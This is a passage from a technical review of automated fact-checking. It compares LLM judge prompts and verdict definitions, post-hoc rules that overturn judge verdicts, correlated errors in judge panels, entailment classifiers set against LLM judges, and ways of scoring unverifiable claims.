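5. The model puts its verdict in a set field of the reply, usually in JSON, a format that programs can read easily.
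6. A program reads that field. It may also check the rest of the reply and change the verdict.

The evidence a judge sees can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On one set of human-labeled claims, the judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5–58.7% when they saw only the text being checked and 77.5–79.5% when they also saw its source, so the weakest judge with the source beat the best judge without it. Showing the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every reported error, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

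### Three prompts with nearly the same labels

Three judge prompts offer a choice between supported, refuted and some version of "not enough information", but the conditions for these labels differ from prompt to prompt. The first is from *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), which had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used a judge to check claims from them. The second is from *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used a judge to prepare data for a training method called Dual-Fact Alignment. The third is from ElementCheck, the system by Wang and colleagues that judges whole sentences when they are simple enough.

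| Verdict | LLMpedia | Dual-Fact Alignment | ElementCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence states the claim, or the claim follows directly | The claim's facts are in the evidence, or follow from it by correct inference | The evidence supports every part and contradicts none |
| Refuted | The evidence explicitly states something incompatible with the claim | The evidence contradicts the claim, or lets the judge infer that it is false | The evidence contradicts some part, and no search result supports that part |
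| Not enough information | The evidence is silent or addresses only part of the claim | The evidence does neither, or allows no definite conclusion | The judge can't verify some part, or results disagree about it |

The LLMpedia prompt adds a rule that "absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence". If the evidence doesn't mention something, the judge must never mark a claim about it as refuted.

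The next table applies the three sets of definitions to the claim that the Halden Bridge opened in 1932 and was designed by Ada Lund. It adds two evidence sets to the usual five, which don't show every difference between the definitions. "Ada Lund was born in 1930" would make Lund at most two years old when the bridge opened, and "Ada Lund designed only one bridge, the Varn Bridge" rules her out as the designer without mentioning the Halden Bridge.

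| Evidence | LLMpedia | Dual-Fact Alignment | ElementCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full confirmation | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Date only | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Different date | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted or not enough |
| Off topic | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Disagreeing sources | Supported or refuted | Any of the three | Not enough |
| Lund born in 1930 | Not enough | Refuted | Refuted or not enough |
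| Lund's only bridge was the Varn | Refuted or not enough | Refuted | Refuted or not enough |

Only the ElementCheck prompt includes an instruction for when sources disagree. The local history explicitly states the claim and the newspaper explicitly contradicts it, so two labels fit under the LLMpedia definitions and the model has to choose. The Dual-Fact prompt has the same problem, although a cautious model could decide that no definite conclusion is possible.

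ElementCheck's definitions closely follow VeriScore's, so two labels again apply when the evidence gives a different date and doesn't name the designer. LLMpedia's wording about evidence that addresses only part of a claim creates a similar but smaller overlap, which should be resolved by a worked example that labels a wrong founding year as refuted.

No sentence in the evidence denies that Lund designed the bridge, but Lund's year of birth shows that Lund was only two at the time. The Dual-Fact Alignment prompt allows a judge to infer from this that the claim is false, while the LLMpedia prompt does not. The LLMpedia prompt is stricter about refuting a claim than about supporting one, since it accepts support that "follows directly" from the evidence.

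The LLMpedia prompt's instructions conflict when applied to the Varn Bridge evidence. The evidence is logically incompatible with the claim, so it fits the definition of "refuted". But it never mentions the Halden Bridge, so the rule about absence would make the verdict "insufficient".

These differences suit different purposes. Saeed and Razniewski wanted to separate errors from gaps in the evidence, and they argue that a judge without their rule would label too many claims false. The Dual-Fact method uses supported and refuted claims to train a second model to recognise falsehoods, and it discards the rest. A broad definition of "refuted" gives the second model more false claims to learn from, but whenever the judge wrongly infers that a true claim is refuted, the second model is trained to treat that claim as false.

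The reply formats differ as well. A language model produces its reply one piece at a time, so written reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. In the LLMpedia format, the explanation comes after the verdict. The Dual-Fact prompt tells the judge to analyse each piece of evidence but return only a conclusion, and ElementCheck's judge returns only a label. Unless the model reasons before it starts its reply, neither judge produces any written analysis. Another ElementCheck prompt, for judging the parts of complex sentences, has a separate label for conflicting evidence, but the system merges any unresolved conflicts into "not enough evidence" in its final verdicts.

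In LLMpedia, a program changes the judge's verdict from "refuted" to "insufficient" if the explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of refuted verdicts. The test is crude, because it would also change a correct "refuted" verdict explained as "the passage does not mention 1932 and dates the opening to 1934".

To test the judge, Saeed and Razniewski showed a human annotator 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia evidence, 33 for each label. They report that the annotator agreed with 29 of the supported verdicts, 31 of the insufficient ones and 27 of the refuted ones. The last number is probably too high, because they also report that the annotator considered only 24 of the 99 claims refuted. The annotator also saw the judge's answer before giving their own, which tends to encourage agreement.

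### Four rules that can overrule the judge

Pavlíček and colleagues saved every verdict before and after their program checked it, so they could tell the judge's errors from the program's. They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a set of adversarial Wikipedia claims) and 100 from AVeriTeC. The judge was Qwen 3.5, a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model. Its reply contained a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, the passages it relied on, the share of the claim that the evidence covered, and a written justification.

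The program then applied four rules. If a verdict broke any of them, the program replaced it with "not enough information".

- **Stance alignment:** for a verdict of supported or refuted, the judge must have marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Coverage:** for a verdict of supported, the judge must have reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
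- **Conflict declaration:** the judge must return "conflicting evidence" if it marked passages on both sides, and only then.
- **Attribution review:** if the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its reasoning, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The stance rule detected the mismatch, but the program could only withdraw the verdict, so the final answer was "not enough information" instead of "refuted".

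In the control test with small evidence collections, the system got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Of these, 62 had annotated evidence, and in 56 of those cases the judge was given all of it and returned a usable reply. The largest group of errors was the 34 supported or refuted claims, mentioned earlier, that the system labeled "not enough information". The table shows why this happened to the 33 for which the judge had complete evidence.

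| Why the claim ended as "not enough information" | Claims |
|---|---|
| *A rule overturned the verdict* | **18** |
| The attribution review withheld the verdict | 8 |
| The verdict field contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 5 |
| The verdict was right, but no passage had the matching stance | 3 |
| The judge declared a conflict without clear evidence on both sides | 2 |
| *The judge abstained* | **15** |
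| It would not infer falsity from a property that seemed incompatible, or make a similar inference | 5 |
| It did not accept a satirical or fabricated origin as refutation | 4 |
| It did not take a step of arithmetic or evaluation | 4 |
| It found an unusual paraphrase ambiguous | 2 |

The division into 18 and 15 comes directly from the saved replies. The finer categories are less certain, because the language model Claude proposed them and nobody validated them independently.

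Some of the judge's abstentions are easy to defend. For example, the dataset counts the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film as refuted because a description calls it a science-fiction film, but a film can be both. Other abstentions are harder to excuse, such as those where the judge didn't divide one number by another to check a percentage. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that the judge had a stricter standard of proof than the annotators. If so, clearer instructions about which inferences are allowed might help more than extra evidence would.

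In all five cases where the verdict field contradicted the reasoning, the judge's assessments of the passages pointed to the correct label. A program that worked out the verdict from those assessments would have got all five right.

### What the rules cost

Across all 293 claims, the rules overturned 24 verdicts. The table counts a verdict as correct if it matches the dataset's label.

| Rule | Verdicts overturned | Correct verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
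|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules made almost no difference to the number of correct verdicts on the Wikipedia claims, but on AVeriTeC they reduced it from 71 to 65 out of 100. A program that always answered "refuted" would have got 66, though the system was still much better than that program at telling the labels apart, with a balanced accuracy of 57.6% against 25%. Across thirteen versions of the system with different search methods, the rules reduced the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts by six to nine.

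Most of the damage came from the attribution review, which sometimes ran on claims that weren't attributions. The word "declared" triggered it in a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the program parsed "states" as a verb.

A better trigger would fix those two cases, so the result isn't a general argument against checking a judge's reply. Pavlíček and colleagues also point out that even a correct verdict is of little use to readers if nobody can trace it to a passage. But final accuracy alone would have been misleading, because the judge looked overcautious when a rule was often withdrawing its correct answers.

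Twenty verdicts also changed when the researchers repeated all 293 requests with identical text and the model's deliberate randomness turned off. This variation doesn't explain the loss of six correct AVeriTeC verdicts, since both totals of correct verdicts come from the same set of replies. A more serious limitation is that the team used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the losses could be different on new claims.

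### Ten judges with the same evidence

To see whether these problems were specific to one small model, the team gave ten judges from eight model families the same passages for each claim. This test preceded the main one and used an older prompt without the attribution review. The table shows six of the judges. The second column counts claims from the 215 that the datasets label supported or refuted.

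| Judge | Ended as "not enough information" | Of these, overturned by a rule | Net change in correct verdicts from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17 | 10 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43 | 4 | −2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44 | 9 | −7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 75 | 21 | −15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 82 | 3 | 0 |

All ten judges left some of these claims undecided, and larger models didn't reliably do so less often. The judges themselves abstained in 391 of the 476 undecided cases. Some of these abstentions may have been reasonable, because nobody checked whether the test passages contained complete evidence.

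The effect of the rules depended on how each model filled in its reply. Muse Glimmer often returned "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, so the coverage rule overturned 15 of its verdicts. Eight of the judges also made the Labor Day mistake, giving a verdict opposite to what every confidently assessed passage indicated, in a total of 27 replies. In 19 of those replies, the passages indicated the correct label.

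The judges tended to have trouble with the same claims. At least seven of the ten failed to decide each of 26 claims, while none failed on 76 others. A majority vote can't correct an error when most of the judges make the same one.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

The usual argument for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on voting. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. For example, if nine judges make independent errors and each gets 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time.

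*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether language-model judges are independent enough for this to work. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three entailment datasets, in response to a prompt asking for a one-word answer. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

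The number of effective votes depends on the number of judges, *k*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors, *r*:

Effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges are worth nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), and one vote if they always make the same errors (*r* = 1). On the MultiNLI items, *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

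| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing between two hypotheses) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The prediction in the last column accounts for each judge's error rates and for how much people disagreed about each item, so differences in item difficulty alone don't explain the gap. Even on the 319 MultiNLI items where all nine judges agreed, the verdict was wrong 29 times (9.1%). With independent judges, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

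The remedies tested did little to help. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the correlation almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem either, since the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

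Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. Of the 51 MultiNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

The comparison with the best single judge is also a little unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify that judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MultiNLI, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. A panel is therefore a sensible choice for someone who has no labelled examples to show which judge is best. Five judges would do nearly as well as nine, since five provide about 1.96 effective votes.

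A panel of judges sometimes outperforms every member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of e-commerce data labels, found this with 21 judge configurations, even though together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller gap between the two correlations, which suggests that developers should measure the correlation on their own task before paying for more judges.

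Shared errors also distort statistics that count every vote as a separate observation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges comparing pairs of answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Treating all their votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of simulated 100-pair tests, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

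## Entailment classifiers and language-model judges compared

Most published scores for classifiers and judges come from tests on different claims and evidence, so they can't show which kind of verifier is better. A few studies have run both kinds on the same items.

### Complete and incomplete evidence

Cheng and colleagues gave two DeBERTa classifiers and six judges 1,625 claims from four datasets. EntailmentBank covers school science, and WiCE covers Wikipedia sentences. The other two, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, consist of questions that take several facts to answer, and a language model rewrote each question and its answer as a claim. Every claim comes with a set of passages that together support it. The verifiers saw each claim with four versions of the evidence:

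- complete: all the supporting passages
- redundant: all of them plus some irrelevant ones
- incomplete: only some of them, and nothing else
- uninformative: a random selection that lacks at least one supporting passage and includes at least one irrelevant one

The correct answer was "entailment" for the first two versions and "not entailment" for the other two, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight verifiers on three of the datasets.

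| Verifier | Science, complete | Science, incomplete | WiCE, complete | WiCE, incomplete | MuSiQue, complete | MuSiQue, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v2 xxlarge (classifier) | 76.8 | 83.5 | 45.6 | 97.5 | 43.6 | 98.0 |
| DeBERTa xlarge (classifier) | 87.1 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 96.1 | 47.6 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9 | 18.8 | 87.4 | 28.4 | 40.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 34.4 | 68.4 | 85.3 | 48.0 | 84.2 |
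| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 67.9 | 44.2 | 97.2 | 31.4 | 98.4 |

On incomplete science evidence, the larger classifier was right 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 34.4%, which is worse than guessing. On complete Wikipedia evidence, GPT-4o did better, recognising support in 68.4% of cases compared with the same classifier's 45.6%. The classifiers tended to miss support, while most of the judges tended to treat too little evidence as enough. Adding irrelevant passages seldom made much difference, although it cut the larger classifier's score on MuSiQue from 43.6% to 26.6%.

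With all four datasets and all four versions of the evidence weighted equally, the smaller classifier averages 79.7% and GPT-4o 75.7%, and no judge beats the classifier. Its lead over GPT-4o comes almost entirely from the science claims. Without them, the classifier averages 77.8% and GPT-4o 77.3%.

### Filling gaps from memory

Cheng and colleagues think that judges fill gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge. In one of their examples, the claim is that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. The complete evidence is that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, that a hemisphere of the earth is a place, and that a place has the most sunlight in summer. Given only the first of these statements, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet still answered "entailment". That statement doesn't mention sunlight, so the models must have supplied the rest themselves.

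The results across datasets fit this explanation. The judges did worst when the missing facts were school science, which all the models have learned. GPT-4o correctly rejected 84.2% of the incomplete sets on MuSiQue, whose claims combine much more obscure facts.

However, some of the gaps are tiny. If the only missing sentence is that a hemisphere of the earth is a place, any reader would supply it, and a judge that does so is applying the loose definition of entailment rather than making a mistake. The test also can't separate a judge that has memorized the answer from one that is lenient, because the claims all come from correct answers or supported statements. False claims with incomplete evidence would help separate the two, since a judge that has memorized the answer would have a reason to reject them.

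Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the main counterexample. On WiCE and MuSiQue, it was about as strict as the classifiers when the evidence was incomplete, and it missed real support even more often. On the science claims, it fell between the classifiers and GPT-4o. It surely has as much knowledge of school science as the other judges, so having the knowledge isn't enough to make a judge use it.

The prompt also affects a judge's scores. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to check the evidence for relevance, completeness and redundancy before answering, its score on incomplete science evidence rose from 34.4% to 62.9%. Its score on complete science evidence fell from 97.4% to 88.2%, and on complete WiCE evidence from 68.4% to 49.8%, close to the classifiers' scores. F1 rose from 76.9 to 81.4 on the science claims but fell from 75.4 to 63.5 on WiCE. Much of the difference between classifiers and judges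 in this study is therefore a difference in strictness, which a developer can change in a judge by editing the prompt.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

All six of those judges date from 2024. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, tested newer ones on whether scientific papers accurately represent the works they cite. Three experts labelled 1,444 citations as accurate, a minor error or a major error. The researchers trained nine encoders on 1,154 of these citations and used 144 to compare them with nine judges that had only instructions.

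The encoders and the judges both averaged a macro-F1 of 0.56, but the judges varied far more, so the choice of judge mattered more than whether to use a judge or an encoder. The encoders scored between 0.52 and 0.60. The judges ranged from 0.36 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.69 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and five of the nine beat the best encoder.

GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage because it had also rewritten the claims and selected the evidence. But it still scored higher than the best encoder, 0.75 to 0.62, when people did both jobs. The encoders also had an advantage, because they had learned from the same experts' labels. The results can't show which verifier is better at detecting missing evidence, because "major error" includes both claims that the cited work contradicts and claims that it doesn't address.

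For biomedical claims, by contrast, *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found that classifiers gave more accurate verdicts than language models that had to produce both evidence and a verdict. The classifiers remained more accurate after the removal of 591 test items whose evidence overlapped with other parts of the dataset. The study also used GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to grade 100 of the language models' outputs. Their agreement with the human consensus on whether verdicts were correct and evidence supported them ranged from a kappa of 0.107, barely above chance, to 0.653. Even among the strongest recent models, one judge therefore can't replace another without a check against human labels.

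Neither study shows whether current judges still fill gaps in the evidence as GPT-4o did. Xu's experiment comes closest. Recent judges sometimes labelled claims supported or contradicted when the evidence was insufficient, but the experiment included only 35 claims of this kind and no classifier for comparison.

### Context and length

A classifier is at a disadvantage when a sentence makes sense only in context. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) checked whether claims software had extracted from chatbot answers followed from the original sentences. They labelled 80 claims by hand without looking at the GPT-4o judge's answers, then compared their labels with its output and that of a RoBERTa classifier.

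| Verifier | What it saw | Disagreements with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sentence, context and the user's question | 5 of 80 |
| Classifier | Sentence only | 32 of 80 |
| Classifier | Sentence, context and the user's question | 12 of 80 |

The middle row is weak evidence of the classifier's ability. One source sentence was "However, it was not implemented until 1998", and the claim was that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The sentence doesn't identify "it", so "neutral" was the right verdict given the classifier's input.

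The last row is a fairer comparison. The added context often exceeded the classifier's limit of 512 tokens (under 400 words), so some of it had to be cut. The classifier also struggled with claims that combined information from several places. The same problem caused two of GPT-4o's five errors. In the other three, GPT-4o accepted claims that went beyond the context. One mentioned "NASA's Curiosity rover" when the context mentioned the rover but not NASA, so GPT-4o appears to have again filled a gap from memory.

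With only 80 claims, the difference between 5 and 12 could partly be chance. Metropolitansky and Larson also wrote the judge's prompt and the labels, so the prompt probably reflected their idea of entailment better than the classifier's training data did.

A classifier can also miss errors when it checks a long document all at once. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* compares ways of finding unfaithful summaries of 700–800-word news articles. A DeBERTa classifier that checked each whole summary against the whole article found only 52% of the unfaithful summaries, though 83% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. HallDetect, which uses the same classifier but splits the summary into claims and the article into chunks, found 96–100% of the unfaithful summaries, but only 58–64% of those it flagged were unfaithful.

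The third method had a language model judge read the whole article and reason step by step. Its F1 ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 depending on the model, compared with 0.73–0.77 for HallDetect. The judges were small models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home computer. The result is useful to someone with that hardware, but it isn't evidence against larger judges.

### When the decision rule causes the errors

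A classifier can look much worse than it is if the program around it handles its probabilities badly. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* gave a DeBERTa classifier and three small judges the same five sentences for each of 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. The table shows the share of claims each model labelled correctly, grouped by correct label.

| Verifier | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough evidence | Macro-F1 |
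|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 base (classifier) | 68% | 89% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 80% | 96% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 39% | 93% | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 27% | 80% | 0.64 |

The rule for combining the classifier's outputs left little room for a verdict of "not enough evidence", so the classifier may be better at recognising missing evidence than it seems. The program separately added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities over the five sentences, giving more weight to relevant sentences. It ignored the neutral probabilities and rescaled the two totals to add up to 1. A claim was "supported" if the entailment share was at least 0.52, "contradicted" if the contradiction share was at least 0.52, and "not enough evidence" only if the entailment share fell between 0.48 and 0.52.

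For one claim without enough evidence, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral. Entailment made up 55.1% of the remaining 3%, so the program labeled the claim supported. The researchers had chosen this rule using 166 claims that all had decisive evidence, so those claims could not reveal the problem.

The neutral probability was above 90% for 61.5% of the 978 claims that the program wrongly settled in this way. A rule that used this probability would have avoided many of these errors, but it would also have rejected some supported claims. On the part of the benchmark where every claim had decisive evidence, the classifier was about as accurate as the judges (74% compared with 70–78%).

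The judges made different errors. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for a third of the supported claims. Mistral labeled 57 of the 152 contradicted claims as supported, a mistake Qwen3 made only twice.

### What the verifiers cost

Balamurali and Cheng make the strongest case for using classifiers to save computation. They had people decide whether 3,000 chatbot answers matched short reference answers, then ran a DeBERTa classifier and GPT-4o on the same answers. Each agreed with the human majority on 83.6% of them, according to the paper's table of results, though its abstract gives 89.9%. The classifier has 435 million parameters, while they assume that GPT-4o uses about 200 billion at a time, roughly 460 times as many.

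Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller judge, was not a good substitute, since it agreed with people on 56% of the answers and its verdicts had almost no correlation with theirs. The task was easier than most fact-checking because the evidence was a short correct answer supplied in advance.

In a full fact-checking system, the verdict may be a small part of the cost. He et al. estimate that checking 10,000 citations costs $110 with a trained encoder, which they treat as free to run, and $121.80 with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Finding the evidence accounts for $100 of either total, because a language model has to read each cited paper in full. Using the encoder instead of GPT-5-mini would save about 10%, or a much larger percentage for someone who already has the evidence.

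Parameter counts can also be a poor guide to speed when a classifier has to run many times. HallDetect makes up to 31 comparisons per claim, so a summary with ten claims could need 310, plus a language-model call to extract the claims. Its developers didn't measure running times, and they acknowledge that a single judge call over the whole document might be faster.

### Consistency

A classifier normally gives the same probabilities each time it is run on the same text. Judges are less predictable, as Pavlíček and colleagues found when they repeated identical requests. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which tested only judges, found that reordering the input changed whether the verdict was correct on 8% of claims. The order of the passages can't affect a classifier that scores each one separately and keeps the highest score.

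But classifiers can disagree with each other. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, the share of texts that counted as entailed varied substantially with the choice of classifier. The results of a pipeline that ends with a classifier can also depend on which language model extracts the claims. Changing that model barely affected HallDetect's F1 on news summaries, but on biomedical answers F1 ranged from 0.46 to 0.67.

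### Using a classifier's confidence

Classifiers also provide probabilities, which a program can use to decide which claims need further checking. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, sent every claim to a DeBERTa classifier first. They accepted its verdict if its confidence was above 0.99, and otherwise passed the claim to a judge, DeepSeek-v3.2.

| | FEVER (659 claims) | SciFact-Open (279 claims) |
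|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy at confidence 0.99–1.00 | 98.5% (261 claims) | 90.1% (111 claims) |
| Classifier accuracy at confidence 0.95–0.99 | 86.0% (93 claims) | 71.4% (42 claims) |
| Classifier accuracy at confidence 0.90–0.95 | 68.0% (25 claims) | 84.6% (13 claims) |
| Judge alone, all claims | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| Classifier first, then judge | 94.0% | 86.2% |

The combination avoided about 40% of the judge calls without losing accuracy. The small gains in the last row amount to about five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, so they could easily be due to chance.

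A classifier's probabilities are useful for ranking claims but aren't reliable estimates of how often it is right. On SciFact-Open, a classifier was wrong about one time in ten when it was more than 99% confident. Results on FEVER are better, perhaps because the classifier's training data included pairs based on FEVER.

### Other ways to combine them

Cheng and colleagues added a line to the judges' prompt that gave the classifier's prediction "for your reference". Much like a stricter prompt, this made the judges, on average, better at rejecting incomplete and uninformative evidence and worse at recognising complete evidence.

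*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* tested a rule that returned "not enough evidence" whenever the classifier and the judge disagreed. With Qwen3 as the judge, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones, and macro-F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The two other judges also did worse under this rule. Many of the disagreements came from the classifier's faulty combination rule, so a better classifier set-up might have lowered the scores less.

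Qwen3 and the classifier agreed on only 31% of the claims, but their shared verdict was right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen3 alone. Accepting the verdicts they share and sending the other claims to a person or a stronger judge would make more sense than labeling every disagreement as missing evidence.

In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) use both a language model and an entailment classifier to check the intermediate steps of a program that answers questions by searching. The language model first checks whether the retrieved text is about the right subject and picks out a relevant quotation. The classifier then compares the quotation with the claim. The program should retract the claim if the result is "contradiction" and search for the missing link if it is "neutral". This division suits both verifiers, since the language model handles the context and the classifier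 only has to compare two short texts.

The hybrid scored only slightly higher than a version that used a language model at every stage. On 181 steps that people had labelled, its F1 was 72.0 against 70.1, and the margins of error overlap. Removing any one stage made the hybrid worse, whereas the other version improved when any one of three of the four stages tested was removed. Ji and colleagues see this as a sign that the hybrid's parts work together properly, but with so few steps the effects of these individual changes are also uncertain. Using a newer model, GPT-5-mini, at every stage didn't help. It flagged about 95% of the steps as faulty and was no better than chance at telling good steps from bad ones.

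### Which verifier suits which evidence

For short, self-contained passages, an off-the-shelf classifier is a reasonable first choice, especially if the claims are common knowledge and accepting an unsupported one would be a serious mistake. If the Halden Bridge were as famous as the Eiffel Tower, a language-model judge given only the opening date might mark a claim about the designer as supported because of what it learned in training. A classifier would be less likely to do so, and it costs very little to run.

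A judge is the better choice when the meaning depends on surrounding text, as with pronouns, or when there is more text than a classifier can take in at once. It needs explicit instructions about incomplete evidence, and a developer should test it on claims with some of the evidence removed. Neither kind is dependable when no single passage is enough. None of the eight verifiers recognised support more than 59% of the time when given complete MuSiQue evidence.

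An encoder trained on about a thousand labelled examples can match an average current judge, though perhaps not the best one. If only one or two hundred examples are available, they are better used to compare several judges, because judges differ so much. For large numbers of fairly simple claims, the best-supported hybrid runs a classifier first and then a judge on the uncertain cases. These comparisons didn't test conflicting evidence as a separate case, so they offer no guidance for sources that disagree.

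## Supported-only and not-contradicted scoring

A verdict applies to one claim, but developers usually want one number for a whole text or model. Suppose a verifier labels *s* of *N* claims supported, *r* contradicted and *u* unverifiable, counting conflicting claims as unverifiable. The score then depends on how developers treat the *u* unverifiable claims.

| Score | Formula | Unverifiable claims |
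|---|---|---|
| Supported-only | *s* / *N* | Count as failures |
| Not-contradicted | (*s* + *u*) / *N* | Count as passes |
| Decided-only | *s* / (*s* + *r*) | Drop out |

The supported-only and not-contradicted scores both have the form (*s* + *wu*) / *N*, where *w* is the credit for an unverifiable claim. Supported-only scoring sets *w* to 0, and not-contradicted scoring sets it to 1. Setting *w* to *s* / (*s* + *r*) gives the decided-only score, because *s* + *wu* then equals *sN* / (*s* + *r*). Leaving out the unverifiable claims therefore amounts to assuming that they are true as often as the decided ones.

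### A ranking that reverses

Suppose model A's 100 claims include 60 supported, 10 contradicted and 30 unverifiable, and model B's include 50, 2 and 48.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported-only (*w* = 0) | **60** | 50 |
| Weighted, *w* = 0.25 | **67.5** | 62 |
| Weighted, *w* = 0.5 | **75** | 74 |
| Not-contradicted (*w* = 1) | 90 | **98** |
| Decided-only | 86 | **96** |

The models tie when 60 + 30*w* = 50 + 48*w*, which gives *w* = 10/18, or about 0.56. Below that A leads, and above it B does.

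The order can flip because A has more supported claims but also more contradicted ones. When two models have the same total number of claims, one with more supported claims and fewer contradicted ones scores higher whatever the value of *w*.

### Choosing the weight

One way to choose *w* is to treat it as the probability that an unverifiable claim is true. If the other verdicts are correct, *s* + *wu* is then the expected number of true claims.

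Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this probability in *FactBench*. Their verifier labels claims from chatbot answers supported, unsupported or undecidable, and uses "unsupported" only when it finds strong evidence against a claim. Two annotators examined 570 undecidable claims and found 57% of them factual, so the researchers rounded the weight to 0.5. In the example above, B would lead by 77.4 to 77.1 at a weight of 0.57 but lose at 0.5.

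The share also varied by model, from 51% for Llama 3.1 405B to 68% for GPT-4o, so no single weight is right for both. The 57% figure may be too low, because the label for claims that weren't factual may also have covered claims the annotators couldn't settle, as it did in the paper's main human study.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the weight in a "hallucination score", where lower is better:

(unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) / √(all verifiable claims)

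The square root makes long answers look worse. Two unsupported claims out of 10 give a score of 0.63, but eight out of 40 give 1.26, although the error rate is the same.

In their results for prompts of moderate difficulty, Llama 3.1 70B had a slightly higher supported-only score than the larger 405B model (75.8% to 75.1%), but the 405B model had a slightly better hallucination score (0.70 to 0.71). The 405B model had a smaller share of unsupported claims and a larger share of undecidable ones. It used more adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". When both models recommended the same book about the Debian operating system, the 70B model called it a guidebook to the basics, which the verifier marked as supported. The 405B model called it a "solid foundation" for understanding them, which the verifier marked as undecidable.

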